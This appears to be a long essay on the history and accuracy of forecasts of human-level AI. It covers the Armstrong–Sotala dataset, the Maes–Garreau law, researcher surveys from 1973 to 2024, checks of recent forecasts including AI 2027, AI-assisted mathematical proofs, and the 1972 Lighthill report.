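Armstrong and Sotala then divided the predictions into 62 by experts and 33 by non-experts. Twenty-one of the expert predictions (34 per cent) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the non-expert predictions (39 per cent). Graphs of the two groups' predictions had nearly the same shape, so Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing detectable. They repeated the finding in their 2014 paper with Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh.

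*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) reports that the spreadsheet of predictions behind that paper had no column for whether a predictor was an expert, which Grace noticed while using the data for AI Impacts. The spreadsheet did have a column for how each person had arrived at the prediction. One possible entry was "expert authority", which seems to have meant either that an expert was relying on intuition or that a non-expert was relying on experts. Of the predictions, 62 had that entry and 33 did not. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

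Some of the results were odd. Kurzweil, Hans Moravec, I. J. Good and Rodney Brooks were in both groups, because they gave reasons for some of their predictions and not for others. The experts included Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the 1970 *Life* article, while Marcus Hutter, who works on the mathematical theory of general intelligence, was among the non-experts. Grace thought the "expert authority" label and real expertise overlapped quite a lot, but not enough to learn much about experts from the comparison.

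Armstrong redid the analysis using four groups that AI Impacts had defined by what each person worked on. "AGI researchers" work directly on general intelligence, and "AI researchers" are the rest of the field.

| Group | AI 10 to 25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
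| All | 36% | 22% |

These shares cannot be compared with the earlier 34 and 39 per cent, because the new window is wider. The groups are also very small. The percentages in the middle column match 7 of 13, 6 of 22, 7 of 15 and 1 of 8, so one different prediction among the "others" could double their share. Armstrong himself called the data "incredibly sparse".

The groups no longer look alike, however, in predictions made since 2000. Among these, AI Impacts found a median date of 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. AGI researchers may know something that their colleagues do not, but it is at least as likely that the field attracts people who already think general intelligence is close. The data cannot settle this, since most of the predicted dates had not arrived when the collection was made.

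### The Maes–Garreau law

A cynical theory about these dates is that people expect the technology to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to copy their minds into computers and live forever. For a talk in Austria in 1993, she collected public predictions of when this would be possible and compared each with the year in which the predictor would turn seventy. According to her colleague Brooks, the years matched for every person, but Maes did not keep the data.

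The writer Kevin Kelly turned this into a law in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007) and named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had seen the same hope attached to other technologies. Kelly's law is that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. His evidence was weak, because only half of the singularity predictions he collected fell within the predictor's lifetime, even on the generous assumption that everyone lives to 100.

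People usually repeat a stronger version, in which the predicted date comes just before the predictor's death. Armstrong and Sotala tested this on the 55 predictions for which they could estimate when the predictor would die. Only 12, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the estimated death, before or after. Some would be that close by chance. A fifty-year-old who expects to live to eighty and thinks AI is thirty years away will fit the law exactly, whatever the reason for the prediction.

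Kelly's weaker version also fits the data poorly. In a discussion under Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions* (2012), the first write-up of the data, Sotala assumed that everyone would live to eighty and counted the predictions that placed AI within the predictor's own lifetime. He found 31 of 65, or 19 of 46 when he used only each person's earliest prediction.

AI Impacts found practically no correlation (−0.017) between people's age and their predicted time to AI. If the strong version were true, thirty-year-olds would tend to say that AI was about fifty years away and seventy-year-olds that it was about ten.

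Maes may still have been right about the people she studied. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* notes that copying a mind into a computer would save its owner from death fairly directly, while human-level AI would not. Wishful thinking could also affect predictions regardless of the predictor's age. AI Impacts suggests checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner.

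### Failed predictions

By 2012, the dates of 15 predictions had passed without human-level AI. Most were made before the AI winter, a period of reduced funding and confidence in the 1980s and 1990s. A graph of how far ahead the 15 had looked was very similar to the graph for the whole collection. In *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong took this as a bad sign for current forecasters, because he thought well-informed people would be extraordinarily unlikely to arrive at the same spread of predictions as their mistaken predecessors.

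AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* objects that failed predictions are a biased sample of old predictions. Predictions that strong AI would arrive soon fail first, while a longer-range prediction made in the same year may still be open.

Suppose that three people made predictions in 1980, three in 1990 and three in 2000. Each time, one said that AI was ten years away, one said twenty and one said thirty. By the end of 2010, six of these nine predictions have failed: all three of the ten-year ones, two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. Ten-year predictions make up half of the failures but only a third of all the predictions, even though the mix of predictions was the same each time. Now suppose that nine more people make predictions in 2010, and six say ten years, three say twenty and nobody says thirty.

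| Years ahead | Made 1980 to 2000 | Failed by end of 2010 | Made in 2010 | All predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 20 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 30 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The failed predictions and the full set now have the same proportions, three to two to one. Armstrong's argument would imply that the forecasters of 2010 were thinking like their predecessors, even though their thinking had changed a lot. If it had not changed, the failed predictions would have tended to have shorter time horizons than the full set.

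The objection is weaker for the oldest predictions. The cleaned dataset has six from before 1980, all of which put AI less than thirty years ahead, so their dates had all passed by 2012. But these six are a minority of the 15 failed predictions, and 15 points are too few to show much about the shape of a graph.

Comparing old predictions directly with new ones avoids the problem. All six predictions from before 1980 gave a shorter time than the overall median of thirty years, which would happen by chance one time in 64. They were probably more optimistic than later predictions. They may also have been more optimistic than other researchers' expectations at the time, since the median answer in Donald Michie's survey, published in 1973, was fifty years.

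After that, there is little sign that predictions changed. AI Impacts compared predictions made before 2000 with later ones by the share of people who expected AI within any given number of years. The two groups never differed by more than about 15 percentage points, which could easily be chance. However, most of the predictions were made within twenty years of each other, so the comparison is a weak test of whether forecasters learn.

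### Is AI always twenty years away?

According to an old joke, AI is always twenty years away. In the original dataset, 34 of the 95 predictions put it 16 to 25 years ahead, making that the most popular range, but nearly two thirds fell outside it. The range also fits partly because Armstrong chose it after seeing the data. He wrote in *AI timeline predictions* that the usual stereotype of twenty to thirty years did not quite fit, but that 15 to 25 would.

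Armstrong and Sotala mention a common explanation for the pattern. A technology twenty years away is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but too far away for anyone to prove the prediction wrong during the researcher's career. This explanation is plausible, but we cannot infer anyone's motives from the dates alone, and AI Impacts considers the evidence for it weak.

A forecaster could also have a good reason to keep saying "twenty years". If they think AI has a 3.4 per cent chance of arriving in any given year, they should put the chance of it arriving within twenty years at 50 per cent, and should give the same figure next year if it still has not arrived. But after a while they should start to doubt the 3.4 per cent, because it gives only a one in eight chance of sixty years passing without AI.

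*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that since about 2020 the predicted dates for AGI have moved closer in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. If AI were always twenty years away, as the joke goes, the predicted date would get one year later every year. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected wait for AGI had fallen from fifty years to five by 2025.

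Some people still give roughly the traditional answer. In spring 2026, the panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* estimated when AI would beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that it happens this century. The median estimate was 2050 (24 years away) among experts and 2047 (21 years away) among superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts.

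### Why experts should be expected to do badly

Psychologists who study expert judgement have found that its quality depends mostly on the kind of task. A weather forecaster who predicts a 70 per cent chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained. After a few hundred forecasts, the forecaster can easily check whether rain followed about 70 per cent of those predictions, and adjust. Experts also do better when the task repeats, when they can break it into parts, and when they agree about what they are looking at.

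Predicting strong AI has almost none of the features that help experts predict well. Strong AI can arrive for the first time only once, and a researcher who predicts it thirty years ahead may retire before learning whether the prediction was right. Armstrong and Sotala checked a list of ten such features, compiled from earlier research. The only one that clearly favoured AI forecasters was that everyone expects them to make some errors. Feedback was still lacking in 2026, when Sarma and colleagues found that the field had too few settled forecasts to check how reliable its forecasters were.

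This part of the 2012 paper does not depend on the misread column, and it gives a reason to distrust experts' dates even if experts and non-experts turn out to predict differently. But it is an argument by analogy with other fields, and it cannot show how large the errors will be.

Forecasters can improve their chances of being right by dividing the problem into smaller questions or making checkable predictions about the next few years. Kurzweil did some of this when he made predictions for 2009 as well as for 2029. Forecasters can also write down their reasoning as a model. In other fields, a simple formula built from the experts' own criteria often predicts better than the experts do.

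Combining predictions may also help. When two experts give dates fifty years apart, at least one of them must be wrong by 25 years or more. According to AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), individual predictions are often wrong by decades, but the aggregate could still be informative. Averaging cancels out errors in different directions, but not an error that everyone shares, such as a belief that the remaining problems are easy.

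### Steady work and insight

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between achievements that need "grind" and achievements that need insight. Grind is work that people already know roughly how to do, given enough time and money. Managers can predict it fairly well, at least when other people are doing the work. Video games, for example, often come out late, but rarely by decades. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is an extreme case, in which the combined work of thousands of engineers produces fairly steady progress.

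Insight means having an idea that nobody has had before, and its timing is much harder to predict. Armstrong and Sotala's example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved when they wrote. In March 2026, eight months before AI helped prove the hypothesis, the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof would probably need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

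The arrival of strong AI could be even harder to predict than that of a mathematical proof, because AI researchers may not know which ideas they are missing, whereas mathematicians knew exactly which statement they had to prove. The problem would be less serious if any one of several ideas could lead to AI, but Armstrong and Sotala thought that anyone who assumes this needs to give good reasons.

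Many forecasters in the dataset assume, without saying so, that AI needs only steady work. They estimate how much computing the brain does, use Moore's law to find the year when computers will match it, and predict AI for that year. The first two steps may be sound, but the third works only if AI needs faster computers and no new ideas. Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often gave no argument for this. Armstrong and Sotala made an exception for whole brain emulation, the plan to scan a human brain and simulate it on a computer, because its supporters had made a convincing case that it needs mostly steady work.

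Insight can be studied statistically to some extent. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, took 144 conjectures from a list on Wikipedia, of which mathematicians had settled 60. The data roughly fitted a simple model in which each open conjecture has a 1 per cent chance of being settled in any year. The average wait in this model is 100 years, but about a tenth of conjectures would be settled within eleven years and another tenth would stay open for more than 230. Hisano and Sornette warned that even this was uncertain, because the list was incomplete and the number of mathematicians had grown so much.

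They were responding to an article in *New Scientist*, which had used 18 solved problems to estimate a 50 per cent chance that someone would settle the P versus NP problem by 2024. The problem is whether every puzzle whose answer is quick to check is also quick to solve. A reader objected that the article had included only solved problems, which leaves out the ones that take longest. The same kind of bias made the failed AI predictions misleading.

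Hisano and Sornette's own estimate of 41 per cent for P versus NP also looks too high. At 1 per cent a year, 41 per cent is the chance of settling a problem within 53 years, the time from the statement of P versus NP in 1971 to 2024. But 41 of those years had already passed without a solution. For the remaining 12, the same rate gives about 11 per cent, and nobody had settled the problem by the end of 2024. For the Riemann hypothesis, the rate gives about a one in seven chance of a proof between the start of 2012 and November 2026.

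## Surveys of researchers and forecasts checked against results

A collection of public statements leaves out everyone who never announced a date. Surveys include some of those people by putting one question to a whole group. In 1973, the British AI researcher Donald Michie published the only early survey about human-level AI that AI Impacts could find. Sixty-three researchers answered, and their median estimate was fifty years. Ten surveys since 2005 have produced comparable medians, mostly between twenty and forty years, and only two were longer than Michie's.

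Michie seems to have offered no option between twenty and fifty years, so a researcher who expected thirty-five had to choose one or the other. The true median may therefore have been well under fifty, but at least half of the respondents chose an option longer than twenty years. Most researchers in 1973 did not expect strong AI soon. The familiar story that early researchers in general did comes from the predictions of a few famous people, mainly Simon and Minsky. Researchers may have been more hopeful in 1958, when Simon and Newell set a ten-year deadline for their predictions. By 1973 that deadline was five years past, and Michie's respondents knew how the predictions had turned out.

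Hardly anyone thinks strong AI had arrived by 2023, fifty years after 1973. So the cautious majority also predicted it too early, though their error was much smaller than Simon's.

### The AI Impacts surveys, 2016 to 2024

Expert opinion had not moved far forty years later. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the philosophers Müller and Bostrom reported a median estimate of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Their definition was looser than the one in later surveys, since a machine only had to handle most professions as well as a typical person.

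Katja Grace of AI Impacts has run four larger surveys since 2016, with nearly the same questions each time. She invites researchers who recently published at leading venues. These were the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML in 2016 and 2022, and six venues from 2023. The two right-hand columns show the years by which respondents collectively thought each event had a 50% chance of happening.

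| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | All occupations automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | About 740 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

For the latest round, Grace's team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, then removed people it had invited by mistake, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues Grace draws on. The results came out only in September 2026, but respondents had seen none of the models of 2025 and 2026, so their answers show what researchers used to think.

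Over eight years, the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 45 years to 18. Most of the drop came between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. Grace also widened the list of venues in 2023, so part of the change may come from asking different people.

The medians also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and then combine all the curves into one. Both steps involve judgement. The "2042" figure is the point where the combined curve reaches 50 per cent, not a year that any particular researcher named.

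The gap between the last two columns is a bigger problem. An occupation counts as automatable once people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. HLMI requires machines that can do every task. Since jobs consist of tasks, those machines could do every job, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for HLMI. Respondents put it 77 years later in 2016 and 56 years later in 2024.

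Sarma and colleagues explain the later date for full automation by saying that it requires economic deployment as well as capability. That does not fit the question's wording, which requires only that the machines could be built. The order of the questions is a more likely cause. Grace put the question about all occupations after a series about particular jobs, and someone who has just pictured those jobs may notice obstacles that they would not think of when asked about "every task".

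In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander suggests that many respondents worked on things like vision programs or robot arms, had no settled view on human-level AI, and made up an answer on the spot. If he is right, both dates are weak evidence, and quoting 2042 without 2098 makes researchers sound much surer than they were.

### Smaller milestones

Grace also asked about 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a school essay. Alexander graded them in 2023, and the 2016 answers looked very accurate. The researchers had predicted six milestones too early and six too late. Only one result fell outside their 90 per cent range. They had been almost sure that AI would have beaten the best humans at the video game Angry Birds by then, but it had not. They had correctly expected AI to write a decent high-school history essay in 2023.

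The 2022 answers do not fit this pattern. Nine milestones had been reached by the time Alexander wrote, all sooner than the researchers expected, and eight fell outside the 90 per cent range. Some had been reached before the survey. A program called Pluribus beat professional poker players in 2019, but the respondents expected such a program in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and met five milestones that the researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

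Alexander thinks people answer such questions with a number of years rather than a date, and give five to ten years for a task that sounds moderately hard, whatever year they are asked. That happened to be about right in 2016 but was far too long in 2022. Between the two surveys, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later, half the six-year shift expected if everyone had repeated the same number of years. The HLMI answers fit this theory less well, because the number of years has shrunk.

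The researchers were also bad at predicting the order in which AI would master tasks. Alexander found almost no correlation (0.1 to 0.2) between the tasks they expected it to master soonest and the tasks it did master.

### Panels in 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has set up a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, who answer dated questions that can be checked later. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert expected AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time. Most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' claims that superintelligence was imminent. The experts also disagreed widely, which accounted for roughly half of the variation in their forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

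The institute's June 2026 forecasts for AI that beats top professionals at non-physical work were 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters. Both dates are later than the 2042 that researchers gave for HLMI in December 2024, even though HLMI includes physical work and the panel had seen more than a year of further progress. The panel also had to assume that the event happens this century, and its dates would be even later without that assumption.

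The news site Cybernews got a different result in a quick poll of 103 researchers in October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22 per cent thought AGI already existed, and another 44 per cent expected it within five years. Yet 52 per cent said it would take a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18 per cent must hold both views, so they either expect the breakthrough within five years or think it has already happened. The sample is small. The definition is also much easier to meet than that of HLMI, which probably explains a good part of the difference from the institute's dates.

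### Eighteen months of forecasts

Many short-range forecasts can already be checked, unlike predictions for dates such as 2047. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of these forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and what they promised within six months tended to take between six and eighteen.

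| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, again above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
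| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

METR is a non-profit research group that measures what AI systems can do. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a skilled person would take. Todd predicted a time horizon of six hours by the end of 2026, which seemed on track in October.

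Todd gives two reasons his forecasts were too low. AI began improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether that would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misread how test scores grow. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20, so a model that has just reached 4 per cent may be closer to high scores than it looks.

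Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Their success is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems, because national output and employment rarely change much in 18 months. Longer-range forecasts will be a better test. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a survey in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public about growth up to 2030. Under moderate AI progress, respondents expected only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points of extra growth. Even under rapid progress, only those from the AI industry expected growth above 4 per cent a year.

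Todd's results depend on which forecasts he chose. He started from an article of his own and added forecasts from the institute's panel, a survey and a few well-known scenarios. A different group was much better at predicting scores on the same maths test, FrontierMath. The research group Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who followed a forecasting newsletter, predicted scores for the end of 2025. Their median for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. Todd predicted a lower score, although he thought he was being bullish and made his forecast months later, for a date a year further off.

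The 421 forecasters, too, sometimes overestimated progress. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, they expected a top score of 88 per cent, and the best model scored about 81. They were close on a test of open-ended machine-learning problems and too low on tests of computer use and cybersecurity. Their worst miss was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they expected to reach $16 billion and which reached $30.4 billion. "Almost everyone" in Todd's title is therefore too strong for benchmark scores, though it seems fair for revenue.

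Because Todd reviewed the forecasts in October, before the year ended, they look more biased towards slow progress than they were. A prediction of three hours by December 2026 had already proved too low in April, but a prediction of twenty hours can't be proved too high until the year is over. Todd could therefore count many of the forecasts that were too slow but few of those that were too fast. His own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue may turn out to be too high. The old predictions of strong AI had the opposite problem, because the most optimistic ones failed first.

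The misses are also not independent. The same models produced the high scores in maths and programming and brought in the revenue, so five misses in one direction may come from a single mistake about the general speed of progress.

### The score of *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and his co-authors included many numerical predictions so that they could check the scenario later.

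Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, scored each quantitative prediction by comparing the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace. A step that was predicted to take ten months but took fifteen, for instance, would score 67 per cent. They found that events in 2025 moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace overall. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was far behind. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5 per cent.

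The overall figure is fairly uncertain because it depends on the method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories, but averaging over individual predictions would have given 75 per cent. The METR time horizon scored either 104 or 66 per cent, because their original graph contained an error and they compared progress with both the corrected and the faulty curve. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent, and Todd uses that figure when he calls the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts.

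AI 2027 has done well so far for such a detailed scenario, even allowing for its authors having graded it themselves. It describes the course of events they thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecasts. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. But the scenario's extraordinary claims are about 2027, and the authors have so far graded only its predictions for the period before that.

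Kokotajlo also wrote a story in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, describing each year up to 2026. He reviewed it with the journalist Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had foreseen that by 2025 developers would care less about bigger models and more about letting them work longer before answering. For 2026 he expected useful AI assistants, hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users (there are more) and no effect on GDP. He was wrong about a flood of AI propaganda, about the internet splitting into rival political camps with their own technology, and about how fast companies could build chip factories. People remember the story partly because it turned out well, so it is weak evidence about forecasters in general, but it does show that someone could extend the trends in AI software for five years and be roughly right.

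The group's forecasts for the next steps have changed a lot. One of its milestones is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for this had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August his median was November 2027, while Lifland's was still January 2030.

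In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving at about twice the historical rate, mostly because of help from AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that this speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. In August, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4 per cent in even the most aggressive version of their model. They now expect that in 2027 a company would prefer AI to a team of the world's best human researchers.

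Other people doubt that one report can support such a big change. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, but that the company redacted the most important evidence. METR itself would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. The commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He also thinks anyone who had listened to the companies should have shortened their forecasts months earlier.

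### The mathematics forecasts

The largest forecasting error that can be checked so far is in mathematics. In 2016, Grace's respondents expected AI to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals in 2066. In 2022, they expected it in 2037, one of the few forecasts that moved much earlier between the surveys. In December 2024, Grace asked when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054.

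Other groups expected it sooner, but still years away. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, at 10 per cent by 2027 and 60 per cent by 2040. Todd's own estimate was 7 per cent by the end of 2027. The median forecast from 17 people on the Metaculus question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* was December 2035 (Metaculus, 2024). Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw such results. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

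In June 2026, thirty mathematicians met at Harvard to grade four AI systems' answers to ten research problems. Between them, the systems solved seven, according to Johnson (2026) in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium problems. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about ninety years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that it can. The proof is also written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. It describes a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth force. A vortex spirals inwards, its core shrinks as it spins faster, and the fluid's speed grows without limit within a finite time.

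An internal OpenAI system found the proof. The company had set it to work on all six open Millennium problems, and up to 10,000 copies ran at once for about 88 hours, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher. So even the people who built the system, who had far better information than any survey respondent, did not expect its success a week beforehand. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, complained that OpenAI had started only after it heard about his work with Levent Alpöge on related problems. OpenAI said its researchers and agents had not seen that work before it became public. The dispute is over credit and data and does not affect the proof.

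Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Anthropic's Claude, followed on 20 November and runs to about 17 million lines of Lean. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times Australia, 2026) reports that two Lean organisations certified it the next day, after independent tools had confirmed that the theorem was the real Riemann hypothesis and separate programs had checked the proof. In October an OpenAI model had proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that he had never expected to see even that in his lifetime (*AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*). A week before the full proof, forecasters still predicted it for 2035, according to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

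How wrong the forecasts were depends on their wording. The researchers who said 2054 were 28 years too late, though they had answered less than two years earlier. The experts who gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 did better, because their forecast allowed for the possibility. The Metaculus question, which requires that the AI worked independently and that a peer-reviewed journal published the proof, is still open. The Riemann proof probably fails the first condition, because Alpöge guided Claude to the right approach before it got ahead of him. The Navier–Stokes proof might meet both once a journal publishes it.

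Todd says he had expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and coming up with new ideas. Many people expected the same, and they were wrong about mathematics.

### From benchmarks to strong AI

Forecasters who underestimated how fast test scores would rise may not be underestimating progress towards strong AI. Some forecasters expect scores to rise quickly but think they measure little of what strong AI needs. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree more about how much a high score means than about how fast scores will rise.

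Half of the 421 people in the survey expected HLMI by 2030. They made higher benchmark forecasts than the people who expected it later. The later group's forecasts were slightly more accurate, but the difference could be chance. This small test, based on a year of benchmark results, therefore gave no reason to prefer either group's date for HLMI.

Benchmark tasks are also tidier than most work. A model gets a clear goal, does one thing at a time and quickly gets feedback on whether it has succeeded. Mathematics is the extreme case, since a system can use Lean to check every step. Understanding AI suggests that a model might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Deep Blue's victory at chess in 1997 is a precedent, although a system that proves new theorems and writes software is far more general than a chess computer.

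Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion from the Riemann proof. He thinks the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. If he is right, it would hardly matter that planning a wedding is difficult to test, because better AI researchers could find a way round the problem. METR's estimate from Anthropic is some evidence for this view, but it concerns how fast AI improves on well-specified tests, where both sides expect fast progress.

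In December 2024, the same group of researchers predicted that AI would reach HLMI, doing every task better than human workers, in 2042 and solve an open problem of Millennium difficulty twelve years later, in 2054. These forecasts were consistent, because human mathematicians had also failed to solve those problems. But AI solved such a problem first, and by a wide margin. The researchers' ranking was probably wrong, as it was for the milestones in 2022; otherwise, HLMI would already be overdue. If the ranking was wrong, the proofs of 2026 are weak evidence either way about how long the rest of human work will take.

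## Debates about machine intelligence from 1973 to 2000

Surveys of when researchers expect strong AI rarely record their reasons. Debates do, but only for the people an organiser chose to invite. Three debates took place between 1973 and 2000: a televised argument about a report for a British funding body, a written symposium on Vernor Vinge's singularity, and a panel at Stanford University on whether robots would replace humanity.

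### The Lighthill report

In the early 1970s the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, was getting more and more applications for AI research. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked for an outside opinion from Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician best known for his work on fluid flow. Lighthill (1972) described his report, *Artificial Intelligence*, as the personal view of a lay person who had spent two months reading and talking to researchers. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found from Lighthill's papers that he had charged for 39 days' work. Agar also found that the council had given Lighthill direction at the start, so the report was less independent than it appeared.

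Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as programs that read printed characters or work out the structure of a chemical from laboratory data. Category C used computers to model the brain and nervous system. Between them was category B, "building robots", which he defined broadly enough to include programs that played chess or stacked imaginary blocks. He thought A and C had produced some respectable results, though fewer than people had hoped. Category B was supposed to connect the other two and make AI a single field, and he thought it had failed.

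Lighthill's scheme was close to one that Donald Michie had drawn up for the same council in the 1960s. Michie was the head of machine intelligence at Edinburgh and soon became Lighthill's main British opponent. Agar thinks the two schemes are so similar that Lighthill must have taken his from Michie's, directly or indirectly.

Lighthill compared the field's results with its predictions. In 1972, "able and respected scientists" were still writing to him that an all-purpose intelligence with as much knowledge as a human was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. But he reported that people who had studied problem-solving programs had generally concluded that it was unrealistic to expect a general system able to both learn and handle a large store of knowledge before the end of the century. He agreed with them and refused to speculate about anything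 after 2000.

Lighthill was right about the twentieth century, but his correspondents were more optimistic than most of their colleagues. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) described the new subject as "here to stay" and included a survey of researchers, whose median estimate was fifty years. Lighthill himself noted that the published claims went further than most people in the field expected.

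### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill blamed much of the disappointment on a general obstacle, the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of ways to combine things grows much faster than the number of things. A program that knows 100 facts can pick three of them in 161,700 ways. With 1,000 facts, it can pick three in about 166 million ways, so ten times as many facts means about a thousand times as many combinations to try.

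Chess has the same problem with sequences of moves. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that considers each of its own moves and each possible reply has to look at about 35 × 35, or 1,225, lines of play. Each further move by either side multiplies that number by about 35.

| Half-moves ahead | All lines of play | Fewest a program must check with pruning |
|---|---|---|
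| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1,838,265,625 | 85,749 |
| 8 | about 2.25 trillion | 3,001,249 |
| 10 | about 2,760 trillion | 105,043,749 |

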